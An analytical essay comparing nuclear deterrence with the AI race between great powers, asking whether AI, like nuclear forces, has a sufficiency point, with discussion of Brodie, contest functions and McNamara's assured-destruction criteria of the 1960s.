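# Absolute weapons, relative advantages and military sufficiency: nuclear arms and AI compared

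## Nuclear deterrence, military AI and the comparison between them

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the Cold War from the late 1940s to 1991. During that time, many strategists came to believe that once a state could absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker, more warheads would add very little to deterrence. Great powers, chiefly the United States and China, now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), which many officials, executives and scholars describe in nuclear terms. A government could, in principle, know that it had enough nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear whether any government could know that it had enough AI.

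### How nuclear deterrence works

To deter a rival is to persuade it that an attack would do it more harm than good. Nuclear weapons do this through the threat of retaliation, which depends on the retaliating weapons surviving the rival's attack. A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is the victim's reply. A state has a secure second-strike force if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. When both rivals have such a force, each can devastate the other even after being struck first. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, or more commonly mutual assured destruction.

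Counterforce targeting aims at a rival's weapons and command systems, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and industry. The choice strongly affects the size of an arsenal, because a country has only so many large cities, whereas a counterforce planner needs more weapons whenever the rival builds more. The counterforce planner also has to find the rival's weapons before hitting them. Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that to disarm an enemy this way, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines.

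How hard a nuclear arsenal is to destroy depends on where the weapons are. Silo missiles stand in hardened underground tubes and can launch within minutes, but they never move, and a rival with satellites knows where they are. Mobile missiles ride on trucks or trains and survive by moving. Missile submarines hide in the open ocean and are the hardest to find. Bombers are easy targets on a runway, but crews can get them airborne on warning and commanders can call them back, which nobody can do with a ballistic missile. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, treats the survival of submarines and mobile missiles as a pillar of mutual assured destruction. Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". Nikita Lalwani said in a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the attacker would have to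 pinpoint every weapon. A state that thought its hidden weapons were becoming visible might feel pressure to use them before it lost them.

Measures a state takes to protect itself can frighten a rival into arming, which in turn frightens the first state. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Missile defence is the usual nuclear example. An interceptor destroys only incoming missiles, but a rival may fear that the state plans to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survive to be fired back. One American report on missile defence counted attacks on an enemy's missiles as part of the defence. According to The New Republic, Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists regarded this combination as a first-strike capability and did not expect Russia and China to accept the American description of it as defensive.

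### What AI adds to military power

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, which improves many other things, some of them military. AI is therefore not a weapon in the way that a warhead is. Horowitz listed three military uses. AI can direct machines such as drones without human supervision. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone video automatically. It can also support command by processing large amounts of data and forecasting what will happen next. Today's general models fit his label better than the narrow systems he was writing about, such as AlphaGo, which only played the board game Go, since a single model can now write software, summarise reports and draft a plan.

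Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already relies on machine learning for much of its first pass through satellite images, because there are too many for people to look at. He also expects AI to speed up weapons research, including the design of nuclear warheads, where the countries with the most test data would gain the most. In cyber operations, a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them.

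The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the gains from AI come slowest in production. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Suppose an AGI works out how to make drone swarms perform extremely well. People still have to build the factories, settle many details of the production process, and then get an army to reorganise around the result.

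History gives some support to this caution, because the inventor of a technology does not necessarily get the military advantage from it. Horowitz recounts that the British navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, thought of it as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz also leaves open how long any advantage in AI would last. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, it should spread quickly and leave the first mover with little advantage. If the important military uses need secret research, or computing power that only the richest can afford, the leaders could pull further ahead.

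The main competitors in AI are the United States, China and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and DeepSeek on the Chinese. The prominence of companies is new, since governments built and controlled the bomb, whereas private firms fund most AI research, for commercial reasons. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, at under $50 billion, compared with more than $400 billion for current investment in AI data centres. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-First" strategy that presents military adoption of AI as a race.

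### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and what for

People in Washington often use the comparison to argue for developing AI faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives examples. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want to restrain AI also use the comparison, proposing a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, or looking for lessons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

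The scholarly literature is more varied than the political rhetoric. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have handed all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. Others deal with strategy between rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Much of the remaining work concerns international institutions, with the IAEA as the most common model, and a newer group of papers draws on the safety regulation of nuclear power stations.

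Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides a ready vocabulary of deterrence and stability, and it can help people avoid repeating past mistakes. On one reading, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and a Chinese government might see a similar AI proposal the same way. The comparison also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since statesmen once took the international control of atomic energy seriously. This favourable verdict is partly due to how Hatz chose the works. Each had to draw on a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison worthless were less likely to appear among the 43.

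Most of the scholars, unlike the politicians, call the overall competition in AI a technology race rather than an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and most of it has nothing to do with arms. They accept that an arms race in military applications could develop within it.

None of Hatz's four headings covers when a state has enough. Of the works in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues come closest. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, the superpowers agreed on restraint only after they had enough weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

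Gibbons thinks the analogy is misdirecting policy, and names three aspects of it that other critics have neglected: command and control, safety, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project. Her discussion of command and control shows that the comparison can be both informative and misleading. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can also decide, almost alone, to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a missile kills within the hour, while the harm from a model comes later and through the people who use it, and there is no nuclear equivalent to selling a powerful capability to the public. At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, several participants objected that the phrase "Manhattan Project" hides the most important fact about AI today, that the government is not the main builder. Gibbons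 wants policy to give the government time to deal with the dangers, and a race would use up that time.

AI capabilities are also harder to measure than nuclear ones. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an essay for the same roundtable, observes that physics allows the IAEA to define a "significant quantity" of uranium or plutonium largely in advance. Nobody can do the same for compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, because data, training methods and design matter as well. Rehman adds that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching radioactive particles in paper filters. The arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might leave no such trace. These gaps matter more for AI than they would for warheads, because a state that relies on its lead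 has to know how far ahead it is, while a state that relies on retaliation needs only a rough idea of its rival's arsenal.

### The argument in four premises

Nuclear weapons are supposed to have a sufficiency point, which AI is supposed to lack. A sufficiency point is the level of a capability beyond which more of it adds little security, whatever the rival does within its means. Of the comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI, this one bears most on arms racing. The full argument is as follows.

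1. The value of nuclear weapons saturates. Once a state has a secure second-strike force, extra warheads add little to its security, an idea that the strategist Bernard Brodie's 1946 phrase "the absolute weapon" has come to stand for. Fearon's example is North Korea. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer warheads, and before 1945 a country in that position would have been helpless against a determined great power without an ally of similar weight. Now the United States cannot safely invade it, provided that a reasonable part of the North Korean force would survive an American first strike.

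2. The value of AI does not saturate. What counts is the lead over a rival, so an advance by one side takes something away from the other, and both always have a reason to want more. Horowitz came close to this premise in an article with Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They hold that nuclear weapons have binary value, in that a state either has them or does not, while the usefulness of AI varies continuously with its performance. That is not quite enough to establish the premise. A capability can gain value by degrees and still reach a level at which more of it adds very little.

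3. States know both of these things and arm accordingly. The premise is necessary because governments act on what they believe about a technology, as Karl Mueller stresses in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. It is also open to doubt from the start. Fearon, who accepts the first premise, complains that even defence experts still misunderstand or neglect what nuclear weapons changed.

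4. AI racing therefore continues where nuclear racing should have stopped. "Should have" refers to the logic of the first premise and leaves open what the superpowers actually did. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, doubts that coming second, third or even fourth to the bomb made much difference during the Cold War. Those who accept the argument expect AI to be less forgiving. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that only going as fast as possible will preserve American "technical overmatch". A Lowy Institute commentary from January 2026 takes a darker view, in which the first state to reach AGI wins everything and both sides therefore race even if they think that the technology may destroy them. The argument does not need a prize of that size. It needs only that no amount of AI makes a rival's next advance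 harmless.

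## What makes a weapon absolute and an advantage relative

The idea that a state can have enough nuclear weapons goes back to Bernard Brodie, a historian of naval technology who edited *The Absolute Weapon* at Yale in 1946 and wrote its two chapters on military strategy. The title soon caught on as a metaphor, according to *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015), but Brodie's argument has more conditions than the title suggests.

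### Brodie's argument

Brodie reckoned that one to ten bombs of the 1945 type would destroy any city in the world. The United States had only 92 cities with 100,000 people or more, which together held about 29 percent of the population. Once those cities had been destroyed, further bombs would accomplish much less. So in any given war, bombs beyond some number would be a luxury. Brodie could not say what that number was, but he gave an example. If 2,000 bombs are enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it hardly matters that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000, whereas the same lead in battleships would have been thought important.

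Bernard Brodie did not expect defences to limit the damage from atomic bombs as they had from conventional ones. On the best day of the British defence against German V-1 flying bombs, in August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 out of 101 and four reached London. That was a great success against ordinary explosives, but four atomic bombs would have wrecked the city. A defence against atomic bombing therefore has to stop practically everything, rather than just thin out the attack as it would with conventional bombs.

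Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this assumed an attacker with no fear of retaliation. If the attacker expects to lose its own cities a few hours after destroying its rival's, surprise gains it very little. A good chance of retaliation, or even just the belief that there is one, is enough to deter it. Brodie concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee the ability to hit back, and that the purpose of the armed forces should change from winning wars to averting them.

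Brodie then looked for situations in which an attacker would have little to fear. The obvious one was monopoly. He thought the American monopoly would soon end, but a state that secretly broke a disarmament treaty might acquire another. A large lead in aircraft or rockets could also matter, though only "up to a certain common level". He also worried that a single bomb on Washington could throw the country into confusion, because the president, all his successors and the top commanders worked there.

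Although Brodie supplied the first premise, he did not expect it to lead states to stop at the critical number. He even thought that stopping there would be poor strategy, since nobody could calculate the number precisely in advance, and governments would want the political credit that came with a bigger arsenal. The later size of the superpowers' arsenals confirmed his expectation.

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, argues that the example of 2,000 bombs against 6,000 holds only if neither side does anything to reduce the other's weapons and every target is as fragile as Hiroshima. A 20-kiloton bomb may do little damage to a hardened target. This is a fair criticism of the example, which leaves out the bombs that an attacker destroys on the ground. It is less fair to Brodie's position as a whole, because he made the survival of the retaliating force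 the first task of policy.

### Jervis and Waltz on mutual vulnerability

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave the idea its fullest treatment in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that mutual vulnerability, more than the power of the bomb, made nuclear weapons revolutionary. In earlier wars, a state usually had to beat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's society, so military superiority protected the population at home. Superiority no longer provides that protection when both states have secure second-strike forces, because the losing side can still destroy the winner.

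Jervis had also explained, in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, why relying on retaliation ought to calm both sides. If one state puts missiles on submarines so that it can retaliate, the other can still retaliate too. Both can therefore have what they need at the same time, which is impossible when each wants the stronger army.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that once two countries have second-strike forces, comparing the forces is pointless. He also thought a country needed only a small force, which is why he was relaxed about more countries getting one.

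The main objection to sufficiency is that a force that deters an attack on New York may not deter an attack on West Berlin, since an American president would have to risk New York to defend it. Some strategists concluded that protecting allies required superiority. Jervis answered that extra warheads would not make New York any less vulnerable, and that the outcome of a crisis would depend on which side cared more and would run more risk. His answer is persuasive as long as the extra warheads cannot disarm the other side. Even so, how much is sufficient depends on the purpose, and a government may have enough for one purpose but not for another.

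### Four meanings of "absolute"

The word "absolute" combines four separate properties of nuclear weapons. They are enormously destructive. There is no effective defence against them once they are on their way. Building more of them eventually adds little, because the worthwhile targets run out. And their value hardly depends on how much effort the rival makes. Brodie's bomb had all four properties in the right conditions, but many other weapons have only some of them.

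Even together, great destructiveness and the absence of a defence do not produce a sufficiency point, because neither protects a state's weapons from a first strike. Suppose two states each keep all their hydrogen bombs at a single airfield. Whichever attacks first wins, so each has good reason to buy more bombers, better radar and faster warning than the other. In this situation, the bomb is what Oppenheimer called a weapon for aggressors. The two properties do help indirectly. Destructiveness keeps the number of weapons needed for retaliation small, and the absence of a defence stops the rival from raising that number with interceptors.

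An advantage has a sufficiency point only if its returns level off and a rival cannot change where that happens. An army needs a certain number of anti-tank missiles for each enemy tank, and any beyond that are useless, but the enemy can raise the total needed by building more tanks. Counterforce targeting works the same way, with missile silos in place of tanks. A richer economy is worth having whatever the rival does, but there is no obvious point at which a government has enough of it.

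### The threshold and the ratio

Economists model this kind of competition with contest functions, which, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain, give the probabilities of winning and losing from the effort that each contestant makes. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two forms. The more common one depends on the ratio of the two efforts:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

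Here x and y are the forces of the two sides, p is the first side's chance of winning (or its share of the prize), and m measures how much a lead matters. With Brodie's 6,000 against 2,000, the larger side wins 75 percent of the time if m is 1 and 90 percent of the time if m is 2.

An absolute weapon follows a threshold function instead:

V(s) = s/N if s is less than N, and V(s) = 1 if s is N or more

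V is the deterrent value of the force, s is the number of weapons that survive an attack and get through, and N is the number that would do unacceptable damage. The flat stretch above N is the important part, and the straight slope below it is a simplification. The formula has no term for the rival's forces, but they can lower s by destroying weapons before launch.

Suppose countries A and B have 2,000 warheads each and N is 300. B could put its warheads on submarines, with half at sea, where A cannot find them, and half in port, where A would destroy them. Or B could put each warhead on its own missile in its own silo. A knows where the silos are, and each attacking warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

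| | A's chance in a ratio contest (m = 1) | B's surviving warheads, if on submarines | B's surviving warheads, if in silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have 2,000 each | 50% | 1,000 | 600 |
| Both double to 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Only A doubles | 67% | 1,000 | 180 |

If both sides double their forces in the ratio contest, neither gains an advantage for the money, although neither could safely have kept its force the same size. Under the threshold function the extra spending is also wasted, but either side could safely have declined it. B already had more than 300 survivors with either kind of basing.

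If only A doubles, B's chance in a ratio contest falls from a half to a third, so B has reason to follow. For a nuclear deterrent, the effect depends on basing. If B's warheads are on submarines, B can ignore the increase, because A has nothing to aim its new warheads at. If they are in silos, A can now send two warheads at each silo. A silo survives both only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which leaves B with 180 warheads, fewer than the 300 it needs. The ratio of A's warheads to B's silos therefore matters again, because it affects s.

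Even then B does not have to match the 2,000 warheads A has bought. About 240 more missiles in new silos, roughly an eighth as many, would bring the number of surviving missiles back above 300, because A would have to spread its attack over more silos. B would fare much worse if each silo held a missile with several warheads, since A could then destroy all the warheads in a silo with one hit.

Under the ratio function, an arms race can reach a stopping point. If the prize is worth R, and each side weighs the cost of its forces against its chance of winning, both stop after spending mR/4, provided m is no greater than 2, because one more unit would then cost as much as it brings in. With m at 1, each side spends a quarter of the value of the prize. But both stop because of cost, and neither is satisfied at that point. Both buy more forces if forces become cheaper, and spend more if the prize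 grows.

"Relative" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a ratio or a difference. Hirshleifer's other form uses the difference between the two efforts. If forces of 6,000 and 2,000 both double, the ratio is still three to one, but the gap grows from 4,000 to 8,000, so under this form the leader is better off. The choice of form also affects whether peace is possible. Two disarmed rivals can never be in equilibrium under the ratio form, because the smallest force beats no force at all, but Hirshleifer showed that they can be under the difference form. Anyone who calls AI advantages relative should therefore say whether they mean a ratio or a gap, because doubling everybody's computing power would help the leader only if the advantage depends on the gap.

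### Battleships, ciphers, interceptors and early bombers

Battleships look like the most purely relative weapon. From 1889 Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Germany sought a sufficient fleet instead. Around 1900 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz argued that Germany did not need to equal the British fleet, only to have one large enough that Britain, after beating it, would be too weak to face anyone else. But the threshold for this "risk fleet" depended on the number of British ships, and Britain raised it by building more and bringing others home from distant stations.

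The value of even a finished battleship depended on what the enemy could send against it. Brodie noted that American warships had very little anti-aircraft defence at Pearl Harbor. Two years later, the navy's ordnance chief estimated that the older battleships had become at least a hundred times more effective against aircraft at close range.

The returns to codebreaking level off once a state can promptly read all of an enemy's messages, but the enemy can then change the cipher. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and the British could not read their messages again until December. So a codebreaker has no lasting sufficiency point, whereas a cipher maker can reach one if nobody finds a flaw in the design. A well-designed cipher with a 256-bit key already has more possible keys than any computer could try, so a longer key adds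 practically nothing against a rival who has to guess.

With missile defence the outcome depends on cost. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that defence currently costs ten dollars for every dollar of offence. At that ratio a rival with an equal budget could stop only a tenth of the missiles, and the retaliating state could cheaply add enough missiles to get back above N. The article then supposes that a country with a lead in AI automates most of the design and production, so that an interceptor costs $100,000 while the enemy's missile still costs $1 million. The retaliating state would then have to outspend its rival to stay above N, so a force that used to be sufficient no longer would be. These costs are hypothetical, however, and the cheaper interceptors would still have to hit their targets.

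Nuclear weapons have been relative advantages at some times and absolute weapons at others. In the early 1950s the American force consisted of bombers at a limited number of known bases. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, concluded in 1954 that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy much of that force on the ground at its overseas bases. The number of weapons the United States needed therefore still depended on what the Soviet Union could hit, although the bombs were no less destructive and the cities no less defenceless. That dependence became much weaker when the first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Whether a weapon is absolute therefore depends on its situation. A warhead that is relative on an exposed runway can be absolute on a hidden submarine, but it can become relative again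 if the rival learns to find submarines.

### The claim that AI advantages do not plateau

In a table in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten things as true of AI but not of nuclear weapons. One is that AI "has advantages that don't plateau". They give no argument for this entry, and the rest of the article is about how AI spreads and how governments might control its use.

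Other entries in the table are hard to reconcile with it. Klyman and Piliero list the capacity to cause mutual assured destruction as something AI has in common with nuclear weapons. If AI had that capacity, its value for deterrence would level off just as the value of warheads does. They also describe AI as decentralised and often openly available, and point out that anyone can download many models only one generation behind the best. That is a reason to expect a lead to be short, but it does not show whether a longer lead would keep gaining value.

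Garrison Moratto uses "plateau" in a different sense. *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (Moratto, 2026) holds that a plateau will come only from control "of the continuum", not from a balance of power. Watts Up With That?'s *Infinite Friction* (2026), published on the same day with almost the same subtitle, describes the plateau as one of "strategic stability". Moratto's claim is therefore about relations between states, while the claim in the Bulletin's table is about returns to a technology. States might settle into a stable relationship, perhaps because they had agreed on limits or because neither could afford to go on, while each still gained from every improvement in its AI.

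Whether AI keeps improving matters a great deal for how powerful it becomes, but it does not settle whether AI advantages plateau, and so whether a state can have enough. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the top laboratories expect performance to go on rising predictably with model size, data and computing power, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. Nuclear weapons kept improving after their value for retaliation had levelled off. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, thousands of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and it added very little to what smaller bombs could already do to a city. Conversely, if AI models stopped improving, two rivals could still compete by running more copies of them on more chips.

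The improvement would also have to keep producing advantages in war, which is a separate question about what intelligence can achieve, and it would have to do so against a rival doing its best to make itself safe. Defenders could plausibly reach a sufficiency point in software, as in ciphers, because a cleverer attacker gains nothing from a program with no exploitable flaws left. Anyone who believes the claim has to show either that defenders cannot reach that point or that the advantages that matter lie elsewhere. They also have to account for the existing nuclear threshold, since a country far behind in AI may still be able to destroy the leader's cities.

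AI advantages differ from one use to another. Once software can examine every satellite image as it arrives and miss almost nothing, a better model adds little to that job until someone launches more satellites or the enemy improves its camouflage. A drone swarm that has to fight another swarm is more like a battleship, in that its owner will want every improvement available. The claim that AI advantages are relative could well be true of swarms and false of image analysis, so it has to be argued separately for each use.

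## How much is enough: American criteria for nuclear forces, 1961 to 1974

In the 1960s the American government tried to put a figure on unacceptable damage, the N of the threshold formula. Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who became secretary of defense in January 1961, brought in economists to judge weapons by their cost and effect. Their Systems Analysis Office, under Alain Enthoven, asked how much damage the United States had to be able to inflict on the Soviet Union after absorbing a first strike, and how many warheads that would take. Leitenberg (2026) regards this as a relatively easy calculation, because once planners have decided what level of damage would be catastrophic, they can match weapons to a stable list of fixed, vulnerable targets.

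McNamara did not start by asking how much was enough. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, pointed out in *Comment on DOD Memorandum* (1963) that the Pentagon had justified its missile plans in three different ways in three years. The reason was the ability to attack Soviet forces in 1961, limiting damage to the United States in 1962, and mainly "assured destruction" in 1963. The planned number of American ballistic missiles changed little, from 1,987 to 2,163 and then to 1,972, while the Pentagon's count of the most urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750.

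### The successive criteria

According to *Additional adjustments in the Minuteman program* (Gordon, 1963), McNamara's draft memorandum of November 1963 required American forces to be able, in a second strike, to destroy 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million people), half of industrial capacity, and the Soviet government and military controls. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, took an interest in this standard because he wanted to buy fewer missiles.

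A year later, on 3 December 1964, McNamara gave President Johnson a different standard in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He wrote that killing 25 percent of the population and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society, but admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was enough.

The version most people remember comes from *How Much Is Enough?*, the 1971 book by Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises the requirement as destroying 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. Enthoven and Smith called this a judgment reached by the secretary and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public.

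The population share went from 30 percent to 25 and then to a range of 20 to 25, and the industrial share went from half to two-thirds and back to half. Some of the movement in the damage estimates came from a change in how Soviet industry was measured. Until 1965 the Pentagon's index gave extra weight to war industries, which stood close together, so a few warheads seemed to destroy a great deal. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) switched to gross industrial product alone, and the estimated damage fell at every level of attack.

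### Where the curve flattens

McNamara's 1964 memorandum includes a table of the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if exploded over Soviet cities. It assumes a Soviet population of 240 million with little protection from fallout. The last two columns here are calculated from the others and show the extra damage per additional warhead compared with the row above.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added warhead | Extra industry per 100 added warheads |
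|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 10% | 50% | 250,000 | 50 points |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 210,000 | 15 points |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 110,000 | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 65,000 | 0.8 points |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 30,000 | 0.4 points |

Going from 100 warheads to 200 adds 15 percentage points of industrial damage. Another 200 warheads add nine points, and the next 400 add only three. The gains shrink because the worthwhile targets run out, as Brodie had explained in 1946. The hundred largest Soviet cities held about 24 percent of the population and 64 percent of industry. The next hundred held only another 6 percent of the population and 9 percent of industry. Beyond about 850 warheads, the planners were aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

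Enthoven and Smith's table starts higher, at 100 delivered megatons, which they estimated would kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another 100 megatons would add six and 13 percentage points, raising the shares to 21 and 72 percent. They too found sharply diminishing returns at higher levels, including 400 and 800 megatons.

McNamara settled on 400 warheads, the lowest number in the 1964 table that meets that year's criterion. Two hundred fall just short on both population and industry. Above 400, additional warheads would destroy little more industry. In February 1966 he told the Senate that the ability to deliver 400 one-megaton warheads over Soviet cities would be a "completely adequate deterrent" (quoted in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, 1966). He used the figure again in his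 "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967.

But the curve alone does not show why the number should be 400. Deaths level off much more slowly than industrial damage, and going from 400 warheads to 800 would have killed another 26 million people. By Enthoven and Smith's own criterion and table, 200 would have been enough. The calculation did show that several thousand warheads were far too many for this purpose, which was the more valuable result in an argument about budgets.

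### A limit on what the services could buy

The figure of 400 counts only warheads that explode over their targets, and the United States had to own many more than that. McNamara's analysts allowed for four kinds of loss, because only some missiles would be on alert, survive the enemy's attack, work, and get their warheads through the defences. If the success rates at these four stages were 90, 70, 80 and 90 percent, about 45 percent of warheads would reach their targets, so delivering 400 would take about 880 single-warhead missiles. If a cautious planner lowered each rate by ten points, the share would drop to 27 percent and the requirement would rise to nearly 1,500, although the standard of damage would be the same.

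A fixed standard let McNamara compare weapons that the services preferred to discuss separately. In the 1964 memorandum he asked what it would cost to attack 150 cities, with a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of the industry, using a single type of weapon. It would take 540 launchers for Minuteman, the American silo missile, at $2.6 billion over five years, or 100 of the new bombers that the Air Force wanted, at a cost of at least $6 billion. The existing bombers would not add much either. The missiles already authorised could kill 105 million people after a Soviet first strike, and about 600 further bomber weapons would raise industrial damage by only one or two percentage points.

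For the fiscal years 1967 to 1971 the services proposed strategic programmes costing $50.5 billion, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He rejected full-scale development of the bomber, a fleet of new interceptor aircraft and deployment of the Nike-X missile defence system. Between 1962 and 1967 the budget for strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion, while total defence spending rose by more than a third. The Joint Chiefs' paper suggests that the war in Vietnam contributed to this fall, which is probably right, so the criterion explains only part of it.

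Assured destruction was also a loose limit. McNamara said in 1966 that the missile force was several times as large as assured destruction required, and that he meant to keep it that way. Gordon had noticed the surplus in 1963. On the Pentagon's expected figures for 1969, the United States could meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles, because its other forces would kill half the Soviet population. The case for buying 950 or more rested on the pessimistic figures. Kaysen suspected that McNamara had asked for the fewest missiles the services would accept and was using assured destruction to justify that number. The Minuteman force eventually levelled off at 1,000.

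The Pentagon used assured destruction to decide how large the force should be, but the war plan was separate. In its calculations for a 1969 force with 1,200 Minutemen, the surviving missiles and bombers would attack 215 urban and industrial targets and about 1,000 military ones. McNamara told Johnson that firing everything to maximise damage to cities would be a poor use of the force. If deterrence failed, he argued, the rest of the weapons should be used to try to destroy Soviet forces that had not yet been launched. The United States therefore kept counterforce plans throughout the years when it officially judged its forces by whether they could destroy cities and factories.

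However, McNamara refused to pay for a large reduction in American losses. The 1965 memorandum estimated that missile defences for 20 cities, new air defences and extra offensive missiles would cost $28.1 billion, on top of the $16.8 billion for assured destruction. Against the expected Soviet force, this programme would cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 130 million or more to between 80 and 95 million. But the Soviet Union could offset part of that gain at lower cost. If it added missiles and built its own defences, a comparable programme would leave 105 to 110 million Americans dead, and the cost of American assured destruction would rise to $28.5 billion because fewer American warheads would get through.

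### Objections to the criterion

Kaysen asked how much assurance of how much destruction was enough. Under the pessimistic assumptions of August 1963, a force with 950 Minutemen would kill 25 percent of the Soviet population and one with 1,200 would kill 30 percent. Nobody could explain why a Soviet leader would risk losing 25 percent but be deterred by 30, and the extra 250 missiles cost about a billion dollars. By November the analysts had raised their estimate for 950 missiles to 29 percent.

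The threshold was certainly arbitrary, and officials outside McNamara's office had other figures in mind. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* records that General Maxwell Taylor thought in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would be sufficient. McNamara argued that the capability had to be beyond doubt and that the exact percentage did not matter. That is reasonable at the flat top of the curve, where being wrong by 100 warheads means misjudging the damage only slightly, but it is a weaker defence of choosing 30 percent over 25.

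Kaysen criticised the Pentagon's pessimistic assumptions. Its bad case combined six unfavourable developments, among them a larger and more accurate Soviet missile force, less reliable American missiles, and Soviet fallout shelters together with missile defences around 10 to 15 cities. Kaysen generously assumed that each was as likely as the expected outcome, which makes the chance of all six together one half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64. He asked how much the country should pay to insure against that. His calculation treats the six as independent, which slightly favours his argument, because a single intelligence failure could hide several of them at once.

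McNamara replied that forces designed for the worst case would leave the Soviet Union no incentive to attack. *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, a later McNamara draft, proposed spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon, a submarine missile with several separately aimed warheads. He justified this partly by the possibility that the Soviet Union would combine heavy missile defences with multiple-warhead missiles, although he called that combination unlikely and had seen no evidence of a Soviet multiple-warhead programme. The damage required had not changed, but the planners kept lowering their estimate of how many weapons would get through. Each new possibility on the Soviet side could therefore justify another American purchase, even under a doctrine meant to define how much was enough.

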